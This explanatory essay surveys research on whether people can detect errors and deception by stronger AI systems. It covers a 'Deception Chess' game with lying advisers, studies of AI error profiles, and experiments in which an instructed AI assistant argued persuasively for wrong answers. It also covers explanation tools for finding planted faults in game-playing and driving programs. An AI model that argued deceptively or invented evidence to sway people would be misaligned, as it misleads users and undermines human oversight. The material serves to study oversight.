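In freestyle and correspondence chess, an engine may be wrong but doesn't try to mislead its user. *Deception Chess*, a post by Zane on the online forum LessWrong, describes an experiment in which some advisers did try to mislead the player. A weak player faced a stronger computer opponent with the help of three advisers, all better than the player. One was honest, the other two wanted the player to lose, and the player didn't know which was which. This resembles debate, except that the liars outnumber the honest adviser and the player has to act on the advice at every move.

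In the first game, the weak player, Alex, played at very roughly 800 to 900 on the US rating scale, and the advisers were around 1500 to 1600. Zane, the honest adviser, estimated the computer opponent's strength at 1200 to 1300. Everyone discussed the moves in a group chat for about two and a half hours. Alex won, but afterwards he thought there was a 70% chance that one of the liars was the honest adviser.

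He had concentrated on judging the moves rather than testing the advisers. He played only moves that at least one of them recommended, took unanimous agreement as a strong sign that a move was good, and avoided anything that looked risky. He found he could recognise good moves he wouldn't have considered himself, and that comparing suggestions was much easier than finding a move.

Alex's judgements were less reliable than the result suggests. On move 17 he accepted a liar's pawn move that was a serious mistake. As an honest debater, Zane was supposed to expose the flaw, but he had overlooked the opponent's reply. Later, Alex rejected a pawn advance because giving up a pawn looked suspicious, though Zane believed the advance would win easily.

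On move 21, deception helped Alex. Zane recommended a queen move, and a liar called Aphyer, who also thought it was the best move, invented a worry that the queen might get trapped. Alex believed the warning and played something else. An engine later showed that the danger was real and that the queen move could have lost the game. Alex avoided Zane's honest mistake and trusted Aphyer more as a result.

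The liars also had less chance to do damage than they expected. Aphyer planned to win Alex's trust with good advice and then betray him, but the computer opponent played so badly that the game ended first. Aphyer thought he could quite probably have ruined Alex's position if the computer had lasted another 15 moves.

The second game had the opposite result. The weak player, Max, was new to chess, and his advisers were rated about 1900 on Chess.com. Max made the decisive mistake on move 22, when one of the liars told him to capture a rook with his knight. The honest adviser insisted that this was a terrible blunder, but Max was short of time and took the rook at once. His opponent captured his queen, and Max soon lost.

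After the game, Max was sure that this adviser had been lying. He hadn't realised that there were two liars, but when he learned this, he picked out the other one with 90% confidence. Max identified both liars but lost, while Alex won without identifying the honest adviser. Evidently, knowing whom to trust isn't enough if the player works it out too late or has too little time to use it.

Max was also unsure of chess notation, which led him to play at least one move he hadn't intended. Because he could follow only a move or two ahead, the advisers had to argue from general principles, and the honest adviser found it harder to show that his advice was better. A more experienced player might have been able to ask for a concrete line of play and check it.

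Zane later said that he organised only two games. One win and one loss, with different players, opponents and advisers, can't give a success rate or show how it changes as the gap in skill grows. The advisers were also people of roughly club strength, not superhuman systems. A superhuman liar could argue much more convincingly for a bad move, but a superhuman honest adviser would be far less likely to miss the reply that Zane overlooked, and these games can't show which difference would matter more.

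## Experiments on predicting where an unfamiliar system will fail

Players who successfully corrected chess engines tended to know beforehand where engines went wrong, for instance in endgames that lay beyond the engine's search. Laboratory experiments can test whether people can predict an unfamiliar system's failures, and whether they can learn to, because the researchers know which attempts failed.

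### A spacecraft that lands in an odd way

The closest test so far uses Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags on the moon. Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023), in *Human control redressed*, first had 119 students play 30 rounds each. The students landed successfully 10.5% of the time on average, and most never did. They then watched recordings of 20 landings by an AI and 20 by a trained human operator. Each recording stopped after 50% to 75% of the flight, and the student guessed whether the landing would succeed. Students could earn money for correct guesses but got no feedback between landings.

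People usually try to steady the craft in the centre of the screen and then bring it down between the flags, but the AI tended to leave the area between the flags and then slide across the ground into it. The AI developed this style over many practice games, in which the researchers set only the goal of landing successfully as often as possible.

The researchers deliberately matched the two pilots, so both succeeded in 60% of the recordings. If the AI had succeeded 95% of the time, a student could have scored 95% by always predicting success, without understanding how it flew. Because the success rates were equal, any difference in how well people predicted the two pilots must have another cause, probably the style of flying. The drawback of this design is that the AI was not superhuman. It landed far more often than the students did, but no more often than the trained operator.

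Some students knew which pilot they were watching and others did not. If a predicted failure counts as a flag, the results convert into hit rates and false-alarm rates:

| Pilot | Failures that students predicted | Successes that students wrongly expected to fail | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, students told | 54.2% | 38.4% | 15.8 points |
| Human, students told | 65.9% | 30.2% | 35.7 points |
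| AI, students not told | 57.5% | 41.4% | 16.1 points |
| Human, students not told | 66.2% | 34.4% | 31.8 points |

Students could tell the AI's failed landings from its successful ones only about half as well as they could the human's. They were right about 59% of the AI's landings, slightly worse than the 60% they would have scored by predicting success every time. The difference between the AI and the human was nearly as large when students didn't know which was flying, so prejudice against machines doesn't explain it.

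The students also didn't notice that they had predicted one pilot less accurately than the other. When Kandul and colleagues asked how many of their 20 predictions about each pilot had been right, they gave about the same number for both. Students who landed more often in the game predicted no better, but they thought they did. A landing rate ten points higher went with an estimate of their own accuracy about two points higher. Hardly any of the students could fly well, though, so we can learn little about real experts from this experiment.

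Another possible explanation is that the outcome of a slide along the ground is determined later than that of a vertical descent. In that case, the shortened recordings contained less information about how the AI's landings would end, and even someone who knew its style well would have struggled to predict them. The experiment also used only one AI and one human operator, so some of the difference may be specific to that pair. Showing people many complete landings by the AI before testing them would help to separate the effect of unfamiliarity from the effect of missing information.

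### What an error profile consists of

Whether practice would have helped the students depends on the AI's error profile, which has four parts. Frequency is how often the system fails. Location is the kind of situation in which it fails, which may be easy to describe (large rings of stones, in KataGo's case) or nearly impossible to describe. Regularity is how consistently it fails in those situations and succeeds in all others. Resemblance to human error is the extent to which it fails in the same situations as a person would, and in the same way.

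Kandul and colleagues equalised only how often the AI and the operator failed. Their failures may still have differed in location, regularity and resemblance, and the experiment can't show which of these differences mattered.

### Which patterns people can learn

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) varied the location and regularity of an AI's errors separately. They use the term "error boundary" for the division between the cases a system gets right and those it gets wrong. In their game, objects of various shapes, sizes and colours pass along an assembly line, and an AI called Marvin advises whether each one is defective. The player can accept the advice or press a button that computes the right answer. Accepting earns 4 cents if Marvin is right and costs 16 cents if it is wrong, while pressing the button earns nothing. Accepting therefore pays on average only when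 Marvin is more than 80% likely to be right.

The rule for what counted as defective was random, so players could not judge the objects for themselves. They could do well only by learning when Marvin failed, and they received feedback after every round.

This learning can be slow and uneven, as one player's record shows. Marvin failed on small circles. The player first learned to distrust small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones and learned to distrust those, but later accepted a small red one again. The player worked out that colour was irrelevant only after that mistake.

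Players learned simple boundaries more easily. They earned more when Marvin failed on one kind of object, such as red squares, than when it failed on two, such as red squares and small circles. They also earned more when the objects had fewer visible features, presumably because there were fewer possible patterns to rule out.

Players had more trouble when Marvin's failures were irregular. When it failed on only 85% or 70% of the objects inside the boundary and never outside it, players still improved with practice. When it failed on 85% of the objects inside and 15% of those outside, the share of players making the best choice stayed close to half.

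The payoffs may explain some of that last result. If Marvin never fails outside the boundary, accepting its advice there earns 4 cents every time. If it fails there 15% of the time, accepting earns only 1 cent on average, with frequent losses of 16 cents. A player who had learned the pattern perfectly might still have preferred the button. Bansal and colleagues also discarded the lowest-scoring quarter of players to remove careless ones, so ordinary users may learn more slowly than these results suggest.

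Someone who has learned when an AI fails can work around the failure as well as reject bad advice. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a study in which people commanded troops in a strategy game with help from AIs that the researchers had sabotaged. One AI stopped attacking whenever an enemy was in the bottom-left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Players who understood this could lure the enemy out of that quarter and keep using the AI. These players may also have been better at the game, which would make the benefit of understanding the sabotage look larger than it was. Still, the paper suggests that a less capable AI that behaves simply and consistently could be a better partner than a more capable one with complicated behaviour.

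Both studies used artificial failures that could be described in one sentence. In the simulated chess team of Maia and Leela, by contrast, no short formula described when to prefer one partner over the other.

### A track record without the answers

Marvin's users found out at once whether the advice had been right, but people who consult a stronger system often don't. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues tested whether people can still learn how reliable an adviser is.

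Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI model that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time with some participants and for the wrong answer every time with others. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

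The table gives the share of participants who adopted the assistant's answer in that last conversation. The first two rows come from separate experiments. In both, the last question was one the participant had felt unsure about, and the assistant answered it correctly about half the time. The last two rows come from a single experiment that assigned feedback at random. In that experiment, the last question was the one the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the assistant was always wrong.

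| Last question | Feedback after each conversation? | Assistant right four times before | Assistant wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Participant unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Participant sure, and right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Participant sure, and right | No | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, people learned to distrust a bad assistant, though 61% of those who were unsure still followed it after four errors in a row. Without feedback, the assistant's track record made no significant difference to what they did. In one experiment without feedback, participants rated the consistently wrong assistant as wrong more often than the consistently right one, but they followed it just as readily.

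The third row of the table also shows a danger in learning only how often an adviser is right. After four conversations in which the assistant had been right, 67% of participants let it talk them out of a correct answer they had been almost certain of. They had learned how often it was wrong, but nothing about where it was likely to be wrong. A superhuman system will build up a much longer record of being right, and people who know only that record will have little reason to object when it is occasionally wrong.

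People resisted false claims mainly when they already had good reason to doubt them. Jones and colleagues pooled their experiments and estimated that participants who were 50% confident in their own answer were almost as easy to persuade of a falsehood as of the truth. At 90% confidence, the assistant was about 17 percentage points more successful at persuading participants when it argued for the truth. This is discouraging for anyone reviewing decisions they couldn't have made themselves, because they will rarely start out 90% confident.

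Without feedback, most participants followed the assistant from the beginning, and a good record mostly preserved trust they already had. In a fourth experiment, where everyone received feedback, a newer model persuaded people 83% of the time, compared with 65% for human advisers.

The assistants in these experiments were trying to persuade, and could invent evidence for a wrong answer. That is a harder test than an honest mistake by a chess engine, which offers a move without arguing for it. When the researchers replaced the conversation with a bare statement of the supposedly correct answer, 17% of participants adopted it, compared with 42% after a conversation. The experiments also included only five conversations, and people who use a system for months might notice contradictions that these participants had no time to find.

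### Telling people where the system fails

If people can't learn a system's weaknesses for themselves, someone who has tested it could tell them. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested this idea with 225 participants on three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. Participants worked alone, with an AI, or with an AI and a warning about its weaknesses.

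The AI was a mock-up whose answers the researchers had fixed in advance. Each participant labelled 30 items. The AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, two of five from one difficult group and one of five from another. In the bird task, one difficult group consisted of two similar species of woodpecker. When an item came from a difficult group, participants in the third condition saw a sentence such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

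On reviews and birds, participants who had the AI and the warnings were more accurate than participants working alone. They were not more accurate on satellite images, where people were already about 90% accurate without help. Comparing participants who had the AI with and without the warnings isolates the effect of the warnings, and the difference in overall accuracy was not statistically significant in any of the three tasks. With about 25 people in each condition, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

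When the warnings seemed to help, they often did so without helping people detect errors. In the review task, participants got no better at the items that carried a warning. Their gain over working alone came from the items without a warning, on which they followed the AI more. Cabrera and colleagues think that warnings on some items made people more willing to rely on the AI for the rest.

The review task also shows that people may make little use of a warning. Each review was either genuine or fake, so a participant who read that the AI was 20% accurate on a certain kind of review could have been right 80% of the time by giving the opposite of the AI's answer. Few seem to have done so. The researchers suspect that participants knew the AI was probably wrong but didn't know whether to override it.

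The warning helped most clearly with the woodpeckers. People could tell the two species apart on their own, did significantly worse when they saw the AI's answers, and recovered when they also saw the warning. On the bird task as a whole, people with the AI and the warnings did better than either the AI alone or unaided people, which researchers call complementarity. So the warning worked best where people already had the skill to correct the AI but had stopped using that skill. With a superhuman system, people will often lack that skill and would need another way to check the flagged decisions.

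Two features of the experiment made the warnings more likely to help. They appeared beside the items they applied to, so participants didn't have to remember the pattern or recognise a case of it. The researchers also knew the AI's weaknesses because they had created them. For KataGo, researchers had to train an adversarial program, at considerable expense, to discover the weakness that a warning would describe.

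### Do errors on easy tasks put people off?

The last part of the profile is how closely the system's errors resemble human ones. Strange errors might damage people's judgement most, because someone who sees a system fail at something trivial no longer knows what to expect from it. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this idea with 577 American adults.

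Participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams from written instructions. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents if it succeeded. The computer drew a random price for each diagram, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price and used the tool. Under this procedure, it makes sense to bid what you think the chance is worth.

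More errors lowered the bids, from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. The average bid was 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

This counts against the simple claim that people abandon a system because its errors look inhuman. Still, there were some signs of an effect. In a questionnaire, errors on easy diagrams lowered people's general expectations of AI more than errors on hard ones did. Among participants who rarely read or watched anything about AI, those who had seen five errors on easy diagrams bid less than those who had seen five on hard ones, although this finding came only from an exploratory analysis.

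But the experiment measured how much people wanted to rely on the tool, not whether they could detect its errors. Two people with the same average bid could differ completely in whether they bid low on the diagrams where it would fail. In the bidding phase, no participant had to judge whether a finished diagram was wrong.

Anthis and colleagues suggest a distinction that may reconcile their result with the Lunar Lander experiment. They separate whether a system's pattern of failure matches what people expect from whether it is clear, meaning that people can see what the pattern is. For example, people know what a calculator can do even though it is nothing like a person. In the diagram study, failing on simple diagrams was unexpected but about as easy to notice as failing on complex ones. The students watching the AI land had neither advantage, because its style was strange and they never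 saw how its flights ended. This explanation is plausible but untested. The researchers propose testing it by tying errors to something inconspicuous, such as unusual characters in the labels, or by scattering them at random.

### Where leading models fail on easy questions

Outside the laboratory, people usually see a few of a system's answers and have to guess from them how it will do on other tasks. According to Anthis and colleagues, *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) found that people who have seen an AI perform one task often fail to effectively update their predictions about another. One reason is that people judge an AI by what humans find hard.

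That habit misleads people about today's leading models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Individual people, working without tools, got about 91% on the quarter of the questions they attempted. So even on questions chosen to be easy for people, the best models erred less often than a typical person.

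About 73% of the models' wrong answers were failures of visual perception, most often misjudging a position or direction in an image, or miscounting objects. By contrast, in a larger pool of candidate questions, people did best on the visual ones and worst on mathematics and reasoning. Someone who checked a model's logic carefully but trusted its reading of an image would overlook the most common source of error.

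The profile is hard to use because the failures are irregular. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and failing one variant only weakly predicted failing another. Gemini 4 Carbon, for example, had a 93.8% chance of getting a question right four times in a row. If its failures on the four variants were unrelated, it would get every variant right four times in a row in 0.938⁴, or 77.4%, of the groups. The actual figure was 80.5%. A user who sees this model miscount the mugs in one picture therefore learns rather little about whether it will miscount them in a slightly different one.

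Kelly and colleagues also measured how often models expressed doubt in their wrong answers. Anthropic's models hedged on 39% of the questions they failed, Google's on 14% and OpenAI's on 7%. The researchers didn't count how often the models hedged when they were right, so it's unclear whether a hedged answer is more likely to be wrong.

These error rates don't show how often an ordinary user will encounter errors, because the test includes only questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models failed. That selection makes the test good at finding weak spots.

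Some weaknesses are much more regular. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) reports results from July on 85 visual puzzles, such as counting the separate regions in a drawing. Three people averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5, the best of six models, solved 10.6% and failed every puzzle in 11 of the 17 types. A user could learn a pattern like that in a few minutes. But there was little overlap in which puzzles the six models solved, so experience with one would have been a poor guide to another. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of 21 visual abilities, likewise found that models had different strengths and weaknesses. GPT-6 Astra came first outright in 11 but trailed Qwen 3.8 Max in perceiving colour.

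A profile can also change quickly. On the visual questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, Claude Fable 5.1 got all four variants consistently right in 30.5% of the groups, and its successor, Fable 5.2, did so in 62.4%. Bansal and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which updating an AI to a more accurate version made people and the AI perform worse together, because the new version made mistakes where people had learned to trust the old one.

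## Experiments on whether explanations help people find errors

Someone who knows where a system tends to fail still has to judge the suspicious decisions one by one. Explaining each decision might make that easier. Some researchers have tested this by asking people to find faults in game-playing programs, and others by giving people an adviser that is sometimes wrong. A few have used explanations to teach experts how superhuman chess and Go programs play.

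### How an explanation can expose an error, or hide one

Suppose a chess program recommends giving up a bishop and explains that the opponent will have to recapture with the king. If a weaker player notices that a pawn could recapture instead, the explanation has helped them find an error in the program's reasoning. If the program gives a line of moves that ends in checkmate, the player can look for a defence at each turn. If it lists the pieces it took into account and leaves out a rook, the player can see what it missed.

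Explanations can also hide errors. When an AI recommends a sacrifice in chess, a confidently worded paragraph about attacking chances gives the player a reason to accept the move without examining it. Ten pages of variations take up time the player could use to study the board.

An explanation is plausible if it sounds convincing, correct if its statements about the situation are true, and faithful if it describes how the system reached its decision. "The sacrifice exposes the king" might be plausible and correct but unfaithful, because the program chose the move for another reason. A player judging the move mainly needs correct statements, while an engineer repairing the program needs faithful ones. A complete and faithful explanation of a wrong decision must contain a mistake or a gap that someone could find, but an unfaithful explanation may leave the mistake out and consist entirely of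 true statements.

### Searching a program's plans for impossible futures

A program that plans ahead can explain its decisions faithfully by displaying its plans. Lam, Lin and colleagues (2021) did this in *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* with a program that plays Tug of War, a strategy game in which soldiers march along two lanes to attack the enemy's bases. On each turn the program considers 20 actions of its own and 10 enemy replies to each, then 5 further actions after each reply and 3 enemy replies to each of those, which makes 3,000 possible futures. Neural networks predict what each future will look like and who will win from there. The program uses this search tree to choose its action, so a bad choice must come from a mistake in the tree or from an option the program discarded.

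Five of the program's own developers and designers spent about four hours looking for such mistakes. They examined 13 games that the program had lost, focusing on the moments just before its estimated chance of winning dropped. In one tree, the program predicted that a damaged base would regain health, which the rules don't allow. In another, the enemy had soldiers but no building that could have produced them. In a third, the program predicted the destruction of its own base, but still planned another turn and estimated some chance of winning. People don't have to play the game well to see that these futures are impossible. The team then wrote a script to look for the health mistake in six lost games and found it just before the defeat in four of them.

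The program was strong, but probably not superhuman. Nobody searched for flaws without the tree, so we can't tell how much it helped. The five searchers also knew the program far better than an ordinary reviewer would. A false step in the tree doesn't prove that the final decision was wrong, and some of the flaws didn't visibly change the program's choice of action.

In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) ran a controlled experiment on the same game with 65 people who had played similar games but had no training in AI. Everyone saw the same display, which showed five of the 20 actions the program had considered at each of two moments. The display contained ten known bugs, all of which came from the program's own mistakes, though the researchers exaggerated the ones that were hard to see.

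Thirty-three of these participants followed a procedure called After-Action Review for AI, adapted from the US Army's debriefings after training exercises. They wrote down what the program had done, why they thought it had done it and what they would change, and then worked through the display one row at a time. The other 32 wrote down only what the program had done, and then searched the display however they liked.

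| Average per participant | With the procedure | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten bugs found | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| Share of reports that matched a bug | 17.9% | 11.6% |

Someone who reports twice as many problems will find more bugs by luck alone. But a larger share of the reports from the group with the procedure was correct, so these participants weren't just reporting more problems. This difference in accuracy only just reached statistical significance.

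Even with the procedure, people missed more than three-quarters of the bugs, although every bug was on the screen. More than 80% of their reports matched none of the ten bugs the researchers had listed. Some of those reports may have described other real faults, because participants could report anything they considered a problem.

Both groups had the explanation, so the experiment shows the value of the procedure, not of the explanation. In an earlier study, *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)* (Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, 2021), participants said the procedure helped them organise their thoughts, and they used the explanations to disprove some of the program's predictions.

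### Letting people test their own suspicions

Unlike the Tug of War experiment, *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2024) let people choose what they saw. The paper's tool searches recordings of a program driving on a simulated highway. For example, a user can ask for clips that begin with the car in lane 1 and end in lane 4.

Thirteen graduate students who had taken a course in AI looked for a fault planted in a driving program. The program drove normally until its car was in lane 2 and directly above another car on the screen, and then it tried to hit other cars. Eight students used this query tool. The other five could watch a fixed selection of up to 40 clips that an algorithm called HIGHLIGHTS had chosen as important.

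All the students first watched two clips of the fault and guessed what had triggered it. Four of the five in the HIGHLIGHTS group included the right trigger among their guesses, compared with two of the eight in the query group. They then used their assigned system to test their guesses. Afterwards, four of the eight students in the query group named the exact trigger, compared with one of the five in the HIGHLIGHTS group. Three students in the HIGHLIGHTS group had started with the right answer and abandoned it for a vaguer one. On the researchers' three-point scale, the query group's average score rose from 1.0 to 1.88, while the HIGHLIGHTS group's fell from 2.0 to 1.4.

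The groups were too small for a statistical test, and the query group had more room to improve because its first guesses were worse. Still, the students' comments suggest why the query tool might help. A student who suspected that lane 2 was the problem could ask for clips of the car in lane 2 with no other car below it, to see whether it still misbehaved. Students using HIGHLIGHTS had to wait for a clip like that to turn up, and one said that even 100 more clips wouldn't have helped.

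The students also knew that there was a fault and that a single event triggered it. A reviewer of a superhuman system knows neither, and would have to think of the right question before the tool could answer it.

An explanation can also suggest which question to ask. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2021 experiment by Olson and colleagues on a program that played the video game Space Invaders. The researchers had prevented the program from seeing the position of its own ship. When people without expertise in AI saw counterfactual states, which are altered game screens that would have led the program to act differently, the share who identified the flaw rose from 57% to 90%. This is the largest benefit in any of these studies. The flaw was also unusually simple, because any human player would constantly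 watch the position of their own ship.

Some tools let people correct a program as well as question it. In *Interactive Explanations*, Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2021) had 13 people work with a program that played a version of Super Mario Bros. None had expertise in the program's training method. A user could ask why the program hadn't jumped, read a comparison of the likely results of jumping and of what it did instead, and then tell it what to do in similar situations. The researchers report that people diagnosed and repaired the program's behaviour. But people could also change its style of play to suit their taste, so a change didn't always mean they had found an error.

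Rachum and colleagues want to compare such methods on equal terms. In August 2026 they proposed a test called EvalXRL, in which a developer receives a deliberately broken program and one explanation method, and tries to repair the program. The score is the share of the lost performance that the repair restores:

Repair score = (performance after repair − broken performance) / (healthy performance − broken performance)

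If a working program earns 100 points in its game, the broken one earns 20 and the repaired one earns 60, the repair has recovered 40 of the 80 lost points and scores 0.5. Some developers attempt the same repairs without an explanation method, so that a method gets credit only for the improvement it adds. Others receive a plain description of the bug, and their results show how much of the difficulty lies in finding the bug and how much in fixing it.

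The proposal has no results yet, and it uses an AI coding agent as the developer, so a good score would not prove that a method helps people. But the researchers predict that at least one method will make repairs worse for at least one bug, and this prediction applies to people too. They expect this to happen when an explanation correctly reports a symptom unrelated to the cause, and the developer tries to fix the wrong thing.

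### Advice that comes with reasons

People who use an AI adviser usually have less time than a debugging team and aren't looking for faults. In 2021 Gagan Bansal, who had led the assembly-line experiment with Marvin, and other colleagues published *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*. Their participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered questions from a law-school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as the participants. People and AI together sometimes did better than either alone, but explanations didn't increase this benefit. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

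The explanations made people less likely to object to sound advice (fewer false alarms), but also less likely to object to bad advice (fewer hits). If the study had counted only how often people accepted correct advice, the explanations would have looked like a success.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments with 3,800 people that tested whether this problem goes away when people can see everything a system does. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple formula that used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some participants saw the formula, and others saw only the price it produced.

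People who saw the short formula were better at predicting what price it would give. But people who saw a formula were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, such as an inflated price for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula showed exactly how the prices were calculated, but the researchers suspected that the extra numbers had overloaded people.

Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, tried to design an explanation that would reveal errors. They asked 218 people to rate how well six job applicants suited a post in insurance and finance. Participants saw each applicant's CV and a suitability score from an algorithm. The score was accurate for three applicants and 40% too low for the other three. Half of the participants also saw a chart of how five factors, such as English skills and final grade, had raised or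 lowered the score.

When the score was too low, the chart was also wrong, and participants could check it against the CV. One chart showed an applicant's English as a weakness and the final grade as a serious weakness, although the CV listed fluent English and an above-average grade. The researchers expected participants to notice the contradiction and distrust the score.

Participants noticed that something was wrong with the low, inaccurate scores. On average, their own ratings differed from these scores by about 27 percentage points, compared with about 15 for the accurate scores. The charts didn't make the inaccurate scores any more surprising. People who saw the charts felt they understood the algorithm better than people who didn't, but their ratings stayed slightly closer to the inaccurate scores.

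The harmful effect was small and came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be replicated. The failure to help is harder to dismiss, because the researchers designed the charts to expose the errors. The standard for an accurate score came from six graduate students, which is weaker ground truth than a solved chess position. But an error of 40% is probably too large for that to matter much.

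### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, who had both worked on the 2021 experiments with reviews and test questions, proposed a general account of such results. Their paper *In Search of Verifiability* argues that an explanation helps someone decide well with an AI only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. If an AI solves a maze and draws its route, anyone can check whether the route crosses a wall, which is much quicker than solving the maze. If an AI highlights the words that made it classify a review as positive, the reader still has to read the review to know whether the classification is right.

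An explanation has to save enough time to change what people do. Suppose an adviser is wrong one time in ten and an unnoticed error wastes 30 minutes. A check that always finds the error is worthwhile only if it takes less than three minutes. If checking without help takes ten minutes, an explanation that cuts this to eight gives people no reason to start checking, while one that cuts it to one minute makes every answer worth checking.

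This account fits the apartment experiments well. A visible formula makes the arithmetic easy to verify, but the arithmetic wasn't in question. To judge whether the price was too high, participants needed to know what an unusual apartment was worth, and the formula didn't help them work that out.

It also fits the Tug of War studies, although there an explanation can be hard to check as a whole even when each step is easy to check. Anyone who knows the rules can see that a base can't regain health, but someone first has to find the bad step, and in a tree with thousands of futures that can take most of the time. Khanna and colleagues' participants found only 8% of the bugs when they searched without a procedure.

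The job applicants are the hardest case for the account to explain. Participants could see at a glance from the CV that an applicant spoke fluent English, yet the charts didn't help. Participants may not have bothered to compare the charts with the CVs, since the whole study took about 13 minutes and they had little at stake. Or the comparison may have been of limited use, because they could see that fluent English shouldn't count against an applicant, but not how many percentage points it should add. They could also already judge the applicants from the CVs, so the charts may have given them more to read without making the task easier.

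None of this contradicts Fok and Weld, who claim that easy checking is necessary, not that it is always enough. But it does make their account harder to test, because if an explanation fails, someone can always say that it didn't make checking easy enough, unless the researchers measured how long checking took with and without the explanation. A good test would vary that time directly and keep the advice the same.

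The account implies that explanations of a superhuman system's decisions should help most when there is a proof that people can check, such as a forced checkmate, and much less when the system relies on an evaluation that people can't reproduce. Most good chess and Go moves depend on such evaluations, so explanations of them would have to help by improving the person's own judgement.

### Teaching experts what the programs know

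In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to teach four grandmasters ideas that AlphaZero uses and people mostly don't. According to Press and Golubev's summary in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026), Schut and colleagues found those ideas by comparing AlphaZero's internal activity during strong and weak lines of play and looking for features that separated the two. They kept a feature only if another program could learn it and it appeared more clearly in AlphaZero's games than in human games.

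The grandmasters studied these ideas through example positions, without explanations in words. They first tried to find the best move in positions that illustrated an idea, then saw AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new positions based on the same idea. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often in the last stage than in the first.

The study had only four players and no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice with this type of puzzle. The test also counted AlphaZero's choice as the right answer, so it measured whether the players had learned to agree with AlphaZero. None of the positions tested whether they could recognise one of its mistakes. But if the players learned AlphaZero's ideas, they should be less likely to mistake sound moves based on those ideas for errors.

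The history of Go provides a much larger test, because professionals gained access to superhuman play in two steps. After March 2016 they could study AlphaGo's moves but could only guess at the plans behind them. From October 2017 they could use Leela Zero, a free program that also showed the moves it had considered, its estimated chance of winning after each, and the continuation it predicted.

*Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021) analysed 1.3 million moves that Korean professionals made between 2014 and 2020. It compared each move with Leela Zero's choice, as the later study of 5.8 million moves did with KataGo's. On average, a professional's move left a chance of winning about 3.5 percentage points lower than the program's choice would have. This gap hardly shrank in the 19 months after AlphaGo's victory, then shrank markedly once players could see a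 program's analysis. Most of the improvement came in each player's first 50 moves of a game. From move 51 to move 140, players were no closer to the program than before.

Players might have improved after 2017 for some other reason, so the researchers also compared players who had access to the programs with some South Korean professionals who had none during the 18 to 24 months of military service required of men. Only players with access improved significantly after the analysis became available. Military service also leaves less time for Go, however, which could account for part of the difference. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) studied 749,190 professional moves and likewise found the greatest improvement early in the game, where uncertainty is highest.

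Shin and colleagues conclude that people learn from a program's reasoning and not just from its actions, but the evidence can't separate the value of seeing the analysis from the value of having a superhuman program to practise with at home. Leela Zero showed players lines they could play through, though it gave no reasons in words, and it analysed any position they set up, including those from their own games. AlphaGo's published games offered neither. Being able to choose what to ask about may matter, since the query tool for the driving program also let people ask about the situations they were curious about.

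### Explanations that fail on the next position

Language models can now produce fluent explanations of an engine's moves in seconds. Press and Golubev tested the ideas in such explanations by checking whether they hold in positions the model hasn't seen. They call each idea a motif, meaning a feature that a position either has or lacks, such as "the player to move has an extra pawn". Each motif is written as a short program so that a machine can check it.

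They began with 100 positions from master games in which the best move gave a modest advantage and another move lost it. Stockfish played on from both moves to produce further positions. They gave a language model four positions that followed the best move and four that followed the weaker move, and asked it to find motifs that were true of the first group and false of the second.

The test for each motif used 24 new positions. Eight followed the good move and kept the advantage, and eight followed the weaker move. The last eight also began with the good move, but the player later threw the advantage away. These look very similar to the winning positions, so they expose motifs that describe an irrelevant detail. A motif's score is its lowest accuracy across the three groups. For example, a motif that is right on seven of the winning positions, six of those that followed the weaker move and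 only one of the last eight scores 12.5%.

When Press and Golubev simply asked eight language models for motifs, the average scores ranged from 3.1% to 17.3%. One of Claude Fable 5's motifs checked whether White's queen was on its starting square and Black's was on a particular square at the edge of the board. This was true of the winning examples but also of every lookalike, so the motif scored zero. Anyone could easily confirm that the queens were on those squares, but their positions had nothing to do with why the move was good.

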